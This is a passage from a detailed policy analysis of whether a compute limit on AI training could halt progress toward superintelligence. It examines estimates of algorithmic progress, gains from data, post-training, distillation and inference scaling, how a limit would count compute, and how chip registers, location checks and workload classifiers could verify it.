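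This approach uses far more data than a line through five models, but its accuracy depends on the equation, which wrongly assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that, among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times more out of their compute than others.

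Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that such hidden differences bias the result if developers choose their compute according to how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also train larger models, the equation counts some of the gain from methods as a gain from size, and progress looks slower than it was. If they use their better methods to save compute, progress looks faster. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, and calls the objection potentially devastating.

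### What the estimates say

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied both approaches to a scale that combines many benchmarks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts its estimate at about 6× a year. Drawing lines on the same scale gave estimates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95 percent) |
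| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, December 2025 | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 400× when drawing lines |
| Scher, December 2025 | Catching up with known capabilities, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80 percent), around a personal estimate of 20× |
| Mertens and colleagues, February 2026 | Progress shared by all developers, late 2022 to early 2025 | About 3.5× | None given |
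| Ho, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80 percent) |

The 3× in the first row is the best-known figure and the one MIRI used, but it is out of date. It covers only pretraining, and its data stop in 2023, before companies used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. Its range comes from the halving time of 4.5 to 14.3 months reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The figure for Mertens and colleagues is a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, converted to a yearly rate.

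Ho's 10× is an informed guess, and Ho admits it might change from one day to the next. The pretraining estimates Ho collected ranged from 1.1× to 300× a year, including error margins, and none fully captured gains from post-training. Ho gets a lower figure, 2× to 5× a year, from one simpler comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

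*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the source of a different 3× figure in circulation, for the cost of running models. It found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by 5× to 10× a year and attributed about 3× of that to better algorithms. The figure is little help in estimating how fast someone could train a model under a limit.

In October 2026, Tadepalli found that estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress still differed by a factor of ten. Tadepalli was calculating whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips or human researchers, and found that knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the answer, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

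### Why is catching up faster than leading?

Scher's rate and the 3× figure differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has it. Frontier progress is how much more the most capable models can do with a given amount of compute because of better methods.

Developers who are catching up have the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it. They can train on the output of the leader's model. The leader may have relied on sheer compute to get there first, leaving plenty of waste for others to remove. Small runs are also cheap enough to repeat many times, so developers can refine them more than they could a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

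Mertens and colleagues found both patterns in the same data. At the frontier, 80 to 90 percent of a model's performance came from its large training compute, and better methods contributed only modestly. Well below the frontier, methods mattered much more. They measured the training compute of the smallest model able to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after correcting for lucky guesses. That compute fell fiftyfold among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 with small developers included. If those falls took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, they come to about 6× and 60× a year.

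A small recent model that matches an older model's test score may still be weaker than the older model at work the test doesn't cover. Developers can prepare recent models for well-known tests, and reasoning models get part of their score from extra computation when they run.

For a halt, the faster, catch-up rate applies to capabilities that models already have. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon, that rate shows how soon a model trained under the limit could do the same. MIRI's planning figure of 3× looks too low for this purpose, especially since its draft leaves existing models in use, so other models can learn from them.

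But MIRI's main fear is superintelligence, which nobody has built. A developer trying to build it under the limit would have no superintelligent model to copy or learn from. Slower estimates of algorithmic progress are more relevant here, although they come from a period when developers could also scale up. So a limit might hold back today's best capabilities for no more than a year or two but delay superintelligence for much longer.

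### Gains that grow with scale

Even the slower estimates may overstate how fast algorithms would improve under a compute limit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions had produced the algorithmic gains of 2012 to 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at 22,000× in total.

They began with a small, modern transformer, swapped single components for older ones, and measured how much more compute each swap required to reach the same loss. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than 2×. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers. All the changes together made a 7.9× difference, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after allowing for untested inventions, such as better data, they could account for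 less than 100× at this scale.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gap between them changed. It grew. Above a floor that no model can get below, the transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093), where C is training compute, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^(−0.067). To match a transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to

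C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ C^1.39.

Dividing by C, the transformer's compute, gives the transformer's advantage, which grows in proportion to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352× gain, and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data gave another 3.7×. The other changes they included gave about 2.6× combined. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The first two, which both grow with compute, account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

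Measured progress can therefore continue even when nobody is inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because each model is larger than the last. But it stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

### Would a limit slow algorithmic progress too?

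Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute might also slow algorithmic progress substantially. If they are right, the gains from inventions that developers already use would stop growing, because training runs would stop growing. New inventions would also be harder to find, since a method that is far better at a large scale may look ordinary, or even worse than the old one, in a small test.

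Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, calculates the difference using figures from an earlier version of the study. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had been held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The yearly rate falls from 3.3× to 1.9×. At the slower rate, the hundredfold gap in the earlier example would take about seven years to close instead of four. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress would be even slower without another invention of that size.

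Forethought concludes that a hard limit on training runs would work better than MIRI assumed. It also cites two studies in which the benefit of mixtures of experts grew with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had treated it as a constant 2×. A growing benefit would make algorithmic progress depend even more on scale.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Applying their trend to 2023 models extends it by about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Spread over eleven years, that is still only 1.8× to 2.6× a year. But other ways of varying the gap gave a far wider range, and researchers have spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs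 than large transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also objects that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because compute was growing and companies wanted to improve large runs. Under a lasting limit, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work best at the permitted size. The past rate of algorithmic progress at a fixed scale would then be a poor guide to the future rate.

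A limit at 10^24 would also let developers keep nearly all the advantage that transformers and Chinchilla's balance of model size and training data are known to gain from scale, because it is about 77 times the compute to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. Developers would lose only the further gains that come with larger runs.

Their study also stops in 2023 and measures pretraining loss. It can't explain why a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a larger one from the year before. Both are transformers and the newer one used less compute, so something other than scale must have improved.

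### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress came from improvements in training data. Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, but is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger collection that included a great deal of machine-written mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Companies also pay experts to write problems and worked answers. Millidge offers this as a practitioner's view, without detailed evidence, and suggests testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data.

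Patel and Han did roughly that in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model design and one public text dataset. They trained different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching model designs improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Updating both multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would take about ten years to close.

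That rate is probably too slow to use as a forecast. The runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning, machine-written data and work commissioned from experts, where companies now put much of their effort. Their split between data and design may also not hold for larger models. They suggest that a small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little spare capacity, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful.

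*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, also attributes a large share of the progress to data. It looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but costs about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2. The post roughly divides this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips better, and 8× from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or just under 2× a year. The author claims no expertise in training language models, and the breakdown is only a guess that fits the total.

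Ho thinks both data and scale matter but doubts that either explains the fastest estimates. Models improved in the year to February 2026 even though training compute grew little, which Ho finds easier to explain with better data.

If data is the main driver, a compute limit would do less to slow progress. Filtering text and hiring experts to write problems take few chips, and developers could use the results in every run under the limit. Better data may also help most at small scales, where a limit would keep everyone. But such data mostly improves the skills it covers. Millidge compares recent models to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam. Such a model could match the test scores of a much larger one without matching its general ability, in which case the limit would be more effective than the scores suggest. This is less reassuring if the skill is AI research, because companies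 can collect data specifically for that.

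## What if capability comes from post-training, distillation or inference?

Better algorithms let developers get more capability from each operation. Developers can also run operations outside pretraining that may not count toward a limit. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 essay that Epoch AI wrote with authors from Google DeepMind. Counting only pretraining therefore missed little of the training compute.

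The essay describes three issues that have since made such counts a weaker measure of capability. An operation used for reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one used for pretraining. Developers also use compute that a sum of pretraining and post-training omits, such as when one model produces training material for another. Finally, a finished model can do more if people give it tools or more time to reason.

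### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

To train a reasoning model, a developer has it work through problems at length and strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was probably GPT-4o with this extra training. Epoch AI guesses that the training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Some of that gain came from running o1 for longer on each question. Epoch AI believes that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

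DeepSeek's published details about R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, allow a firmer figure. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model that had about the same pretraining loss but a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

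Reinforcement learning took little compute at first because developers did little of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute they used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the model it was built on. A limit that counted only pretraining would have counted none of the new compute used for Composer 1.5, because Cursor started from the same pretrained model as for the previous version.

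Small experiments also suggest that the best share of total compute to use for reinforcement learning grows with scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), that share rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the trend may not hold for large ones.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that reinforcement learning can keep delivering such gains. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord writes that a model late in pretraining gets roughly 3 bits of new information from every token. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score, it may have to write 10,000 tokens or more to get a single bit, and a million on the longest tasks. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of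 compute, and suspects that it therefore improves the skills developers train for but few others.

The argument sets a ceiling on what a model can learn, and Ord concedes that some bits are worth much more than others. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the method has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel still saw major gains coming from more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Those models were therefore below the compute threshold in California's law, though Anthropic was among the leading AI companies.

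### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer may train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, or train it on text the teacher generated.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters, and its training took about 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. The reduction in compute is usually smaller when a distilled model is compared with an equally capable model trained without a teacher. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) plot results in which the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than undistilled ones for the same performance. They advise regulators to allow for a reduction of up to about tenfold. With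 a tenfold reduction, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP could match a model that would take 10^25 FLOP to train without a teacher.

Distillation mostly gives a model abilities that another model already has. This limits the danger if the teacher model is harmless, but the student can surpass its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related method, kickstarting, which is designed to allow this.

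The total compute behind a distilled model includes training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one, Behemoth. Epoch AI's compute estimates leave out ancillary work such as generating synthetic data, so they may understate the compute used for models like these. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, generating the data took about 25 percent of the pretraining budget.

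### Longer and repeated reasoning

A user can also get more from a finished model by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning or by having it try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time would have an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Those attempts take a hundred times the compute of one attempt and no further training. Repeated attempts work well if the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program. If the user has to take the most common answer instead, more attempts help only when the correct answer is more common than any wrong one.

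Several estimates say how much inference compute can replace training compute:

| Source | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI estimate from 2023, cited by Ord | 10× | 3× to 10× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100× to 1,000× | About 100× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000× to 1,000,000× | 1,000× to 10,000× |

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) reports more recent data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the trade-off as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, which would be a factor of 25. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2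 orders of magnitude.

Counting tokens also overstates the compute the substitution needs, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so fourteen times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the operations.

Extra thinking helps some models and tasks much more than others. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models OpenAI released on the same day. The larger took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Large models generally had the advantage on harder tests, which suggests that a limit on training compute would still restrict what inference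 can achieve.

The gains also levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every half-year of data, although on most tests that number grew over time. The data are sparse and don't cover repeated attempts with filtering. In November, Tillman reported in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that some models now keep improving far beyond the most compute they used on any one task in training. Tillman expects the ceiling to rise further as developers get better at managing long contexts and teams of agents. A limit based on today's plateaus could therefore become too loose even if training compute doesn't change.

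### Scoring training and inference together

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, propose a measure that includes both kinds of compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute).

The weights a and b determine how much each kind of compute counts. Suppose a is 1 and, following Ruiloba Portilla's stated trade-off, b is 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.71. With base-10 logarithms, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses 10^15 FLOP per task scores 25 + 0.71 × 15, or about 35.7. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10^15 FLOP is enough for about 5,000 tokens.

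A second model has 10^24 FLOP of training, a tenth as much as the first, but uses 10^18 FLOP per task. It scores 24 + 0.71 × 18, or about 36.9, so it ranks higher. To reach the same score with 10^15 FLOP per task, a developer would need about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP of training. If the trade-off is 14-fold rather than 25-fold, that figure rises to 3.9 × 10^26.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the measure imperfect. It has no plateau, so it implies that enough inference compute can make up for any lack of training. The right weights for the measure also differ between tasks.

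The score also poses a problem for a halt because users decide after training how long a model thinks, so a developer can't calculate the score in advance. Regulators could assume a worst case, such as 10^19 FLOP per task, but if they assumed the same figure for every model, the second term would be constant and the score would work exactly like a training limit with a lower threshold.

A government choosing a training limit needs to ask what a model just below it could do with a very large inference budget. Ord (2025) suggests in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla thinks performance plateaus make such a large jump less likely, but still wants thresholds to allow for some jump.

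### Turning inference into training

Developers can also use a model's best reasoning to train its successor. Ord describes a loop in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give equally good answers with less thinking, and then repeats the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure used it thousands of times to look ahead and find better moves than the network found alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 36 hours, the system was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. By the end of training, the network could play at a professional level without search.

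Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so it was easy to tell which moves had worked. Ord didn't know of any laboratory that had made the full loop work for language models by October 2025, and thought it might stall quickly or work only in fields such as mathematics and coding. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe such a loop in public data either, but found that conditions for one were improving. The cost of reaching a given level of performance on a standard set of benchmarks was falling by a median of 73-fold a year, so developers could generate reasoning to train models on ever more cheaply.

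A compute limit can restrain training on model-generated data if it counts the operations used to generate that data. A million worked answers at 10^18 FLOP each would take 10^24 FLOP, the whole allowance for a training run under MIRI's draft. If the limit counted only the new model's training, the compute used to produce the answers would not count toward it.

### Do rules based on pretraining lose their grip?

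In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that most rules for advanced AI assume that progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs. Such runs need scarce chips and a lot of power, so regulators can detect them in advance, and only a few rich companies can afford them. Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest capability that developers can reach through pretraining alone. If data or money runs short at that frontier, companies will turn to other methods. More companies could then compete to build the most advanced AI, in more varied ways, and regulators would no longer be able to use a compute threshold to identify which ones to watch.

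Caputo cited early reports of disappointing pretraining runs and an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, compared with some 15 trillion used for leading models. Caputo's stronger prediction, that pretraining would stop driving progress, has not come true so far. Lorica reports that as pretraining loss has improved across successive OpenAI and Anthropic models, the models have also advanced in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Caputo's warning about other sources of ability has held up better, as o1 and o3 show.

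A cap on pretraining could speed up the shift to post-training. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that such a cap would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

In September 2026, Ansari reviewed how the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code for frontier AI treat inference. None of their thresholds attaches a duty to it. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice does require developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. But the requirement helps only once a model is under scrutiny, and with a halt trigger, a model below the threshold might never get that scrutiny.

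It is hard to write a rule for inference compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that several people may run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other, and that it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins. A model may also look up an answer that took someone else a great deal of computation to produce. And if an agent keeps learning during use, it can turn long reasoning into a single quick step, so a count of its later inference would miss the computation that produced that ability.

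### What would a training limit have to count?

According to the AI Act's recitals, the EU's compute total covers fine-tuning, synthetic data and any other work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language models in two sizes, shows how a developer applies the Commission's guidelines. The developer also counted the 32 chips that ran a separate model to judge answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's 2025 essay had listed the compute used for such feedback among the things regulators missed.

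The following invented example shows how much the choice matters under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Compute included | Amount (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Running models that judge the answers | 0.5 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Running a teacher to generate training data | 1.5 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
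| More reinforcement learning a year later | 3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |

Pretraining alone uses 40 percent of the limit. Adding everything else except the teacher's own training takes the total past the limit in the second year, although no single run came close. If the count restarted with each run, a developer could keep improving one model indefinitely. The count therefore has to be a running total for each model, even when another company takes the model over.

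Counting every small adjustment to a model would be impractical. Pistillo and Villalobos note that one website hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They would count fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15 percent of the original training compute. They base the figure on the Chinchilla scaling law, under which 14.4 percent more compute cuts the loss by 2 percent, about the smallest improvement researchers can reliably detect.

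That exemption is too generous for a halt. If Epoch AI is right that o1's extra training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, the rule would have exempted the training behind one of the largest jumps in ability of recent years. The 15 percent figure is based on the assumption that an operation spent on fine-tuning adds about as much capability as one spent on pretraining, but reinforcement learning can add far more. A fixed allowance in FLOP would be safer than a percentage, because a percentage permits the most additional training for the largest models.

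The teacher's training is the hardest item to handle. If it counts in full, no developer could legally distil even a tiny, harmless model from a teacher above the limit. If it doesn't count at all, a student can benefit from a huge training run that adds nothing to its total. One compromise is to multiply the student's compute by up to ten, in line with the saving that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest. At a factor of ten, the 4 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining in the example would count as 4 × 10^24, well over the limit. But an inspector would have to find out whether the training text came from another model, and couldn't tell that from a count of operations.

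Ord considers a two-level rule for scrutiny. It would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that have been post-trained for long reasoning. This would catch models like o1 more reliably, but the boundary would be less clear.

The total becomes less exact as more things are counted. Reinforcement learning alternates between writing answers and learning from them, so chips spend much of the time running below full speed. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5 to 20 percent utilisation for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. In *Thomson*, measured utilisation in the first stage of reinforcement learning was 35 percent, plus or minus 16.5 points. That uncertainty is nearly half the estimate, whereas the Commission asks for totals accurate to within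 30 percent.

### Would dangerous post-training or inference need large clusters?

Supporters of a compute limit can answer that these methods also use a lot of chips. Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups with modest resources. Barnett similarly argues that if models become dangerous only with very large amounts of inference, people may need big clusters that governments already monitor.

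A proposal can also limit post-training separately. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft sets a strict limit, at 10^23 FLOP for existing models. This limit is harder to break in secret because reinforcement learning uses only a small share of a chip's capacity. At Epoch AI's figure of 5 to 20 percent utilisation, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need between six months and two years to reach the limit, rather than the 73 days that follow from MIRI's assumptions. But if reinforcement learning keeps getting more efficient, developers can achieve more within the same limit.

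The reply is weaker for inference, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may run on only a few. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10^19 FLOP on a task, 10,000 times the 10^15 in the earlier example. That is enough for 50 million tokens. Sixteen H100s running at 10 percent of their 8-bit peak could do this in about 53 minutes if the model made many attempts in parallel, and no government would notice an unregistered cluster being used for that long.

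A million such tasks would take the same cluster a hundred years. The reply therefore holds for uses that need a lot of reasoning, such as replacing a large research staff, but not for someone who needs only a few very good answers, and Ord mentions help with chemical or biological weapons as an example of this. Automated AI research is the more relevant danger for preventing superintelligence, so monitoring large clusters would still achieve much of what MIRI wants.

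Even that protection may weaken with time. Epoch AI's reply to Ord points out that the cost of reaching a given capability through inference falls rapidly. Research that needs a monitored data centre in one year might therefore fit on far fewer chips a few years later. Ansari assesses 20 possible ways to govern inference and judges that the basic technology for 15 is already in commercial use, but finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

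## Can a compute limit be verified?

With 2026 tools, inspectors could probably verify a limit on large training runs in known data centres. They would be much less likely to catch a government that hid the roughly 1,000 chips needed to exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within two weeks.

### Few factories and few owners

Anyone can copy a training method or a dataset in seconds, but making an AI chip takes some of the most complex factories ever built. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need. They add that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher (2025) estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories in the world produce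 all the logic dies, the parts of AI chips that do the calculating. Inspectors could record everything that leaves these factories.

Ownership is concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks about 16 million of them were running.

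Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the 20 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI has matched just 15 percent of the chips to the buildings that house them, although it looked only for the largest sites.

### Recording new chips

A chip register would assign every chip an ID at the factory and record each sale until the chip is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 ways to monitor or control chips, calls such a register "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no new science. For now, governments have manufacturers' sales records, customs data and export controls.

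Those records are unreliable if buyers lie about who they are, because a factory can count its chips perfectly and still not know who ends up with them. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Regulators could also check where a chip is after it is sold. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Several dozen servers around the world could show roughly which country a chip is in, though not which building.

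Nvidia had built optional software for this by December 2025 and demonstrated it privately, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks, using signals like these, facility inspections or statements from companies. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026, the Senate was still considering including the bill in its annual defence act.

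Estimates of the cost differ. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" in its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, perhaps partly because its system includes physical inspections. CSET thinks location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. Leads are useful to an agency that enforces export rules, but they are not enough for a treaty partner that wants to know that no large group of chips is missing.

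### Bringing existing chips into declared sites

Once owners have declared their chips, inspectors can count them and compare the total with the register. No country requires this today, but most of the work would involve a few large companies whose data centres are easy to find. Scher relies mostly on the law for smaller owners. Even a small cluster costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the owners are mainly companies, and most companies would obey or have an employee willing to report them. Scher is less sure how one country could check that another had collected its citizens' chips.

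Gathering chips in declared sites, as MIRI's draft requires for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, also makes the limit easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors stopped trusting their other methods, the operator could cut the power to a whole site from one place.

The main difficulty is the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Smuggling has continued since, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade.

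Losing track of 3 percent of the world's chips might be acceptable for a rule meant to slow a rival, but it is a lot for a ban on training. One percent of the smuggled chips, gathered in one place and running at the speed MIRI assumes, could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in under two days.

However, if China joined an agreement, it could probably find and declare many of the chips that smugglers hid from American officials. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal within China, and sellers advertise openly enough for journalists to find them. The United States would have trouble checking China's declaration, because smuggling leaves no reliable record of how many chips there should be.

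Barnett considers tracking new chips much easier than finding old ones. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips, and they may refuse to declare chips in military data centres. Each year without a chip register therefore adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. The simplest evidence is the data that cloud companies already collect for billing, such as the type of chip, the hours used and the network traffic. From the chips and hours, inspectors can calculate the most compute a customer could have used for training. If that is below the limit, they don't need to know anything else about the job. These records don't cover companies that use their own hardware.

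A cluster large enough to break the limit may be running only inference, which MIRI's draft allows. Software can recognise training from patterns in power use, memory traffic and communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

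Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 jobs, including 10 forbidden training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs, along with about 50 permitted jobs. Reinforcement learning runs are harder to detect because the model spends much of the run writing answers, as it does in ordinary use.

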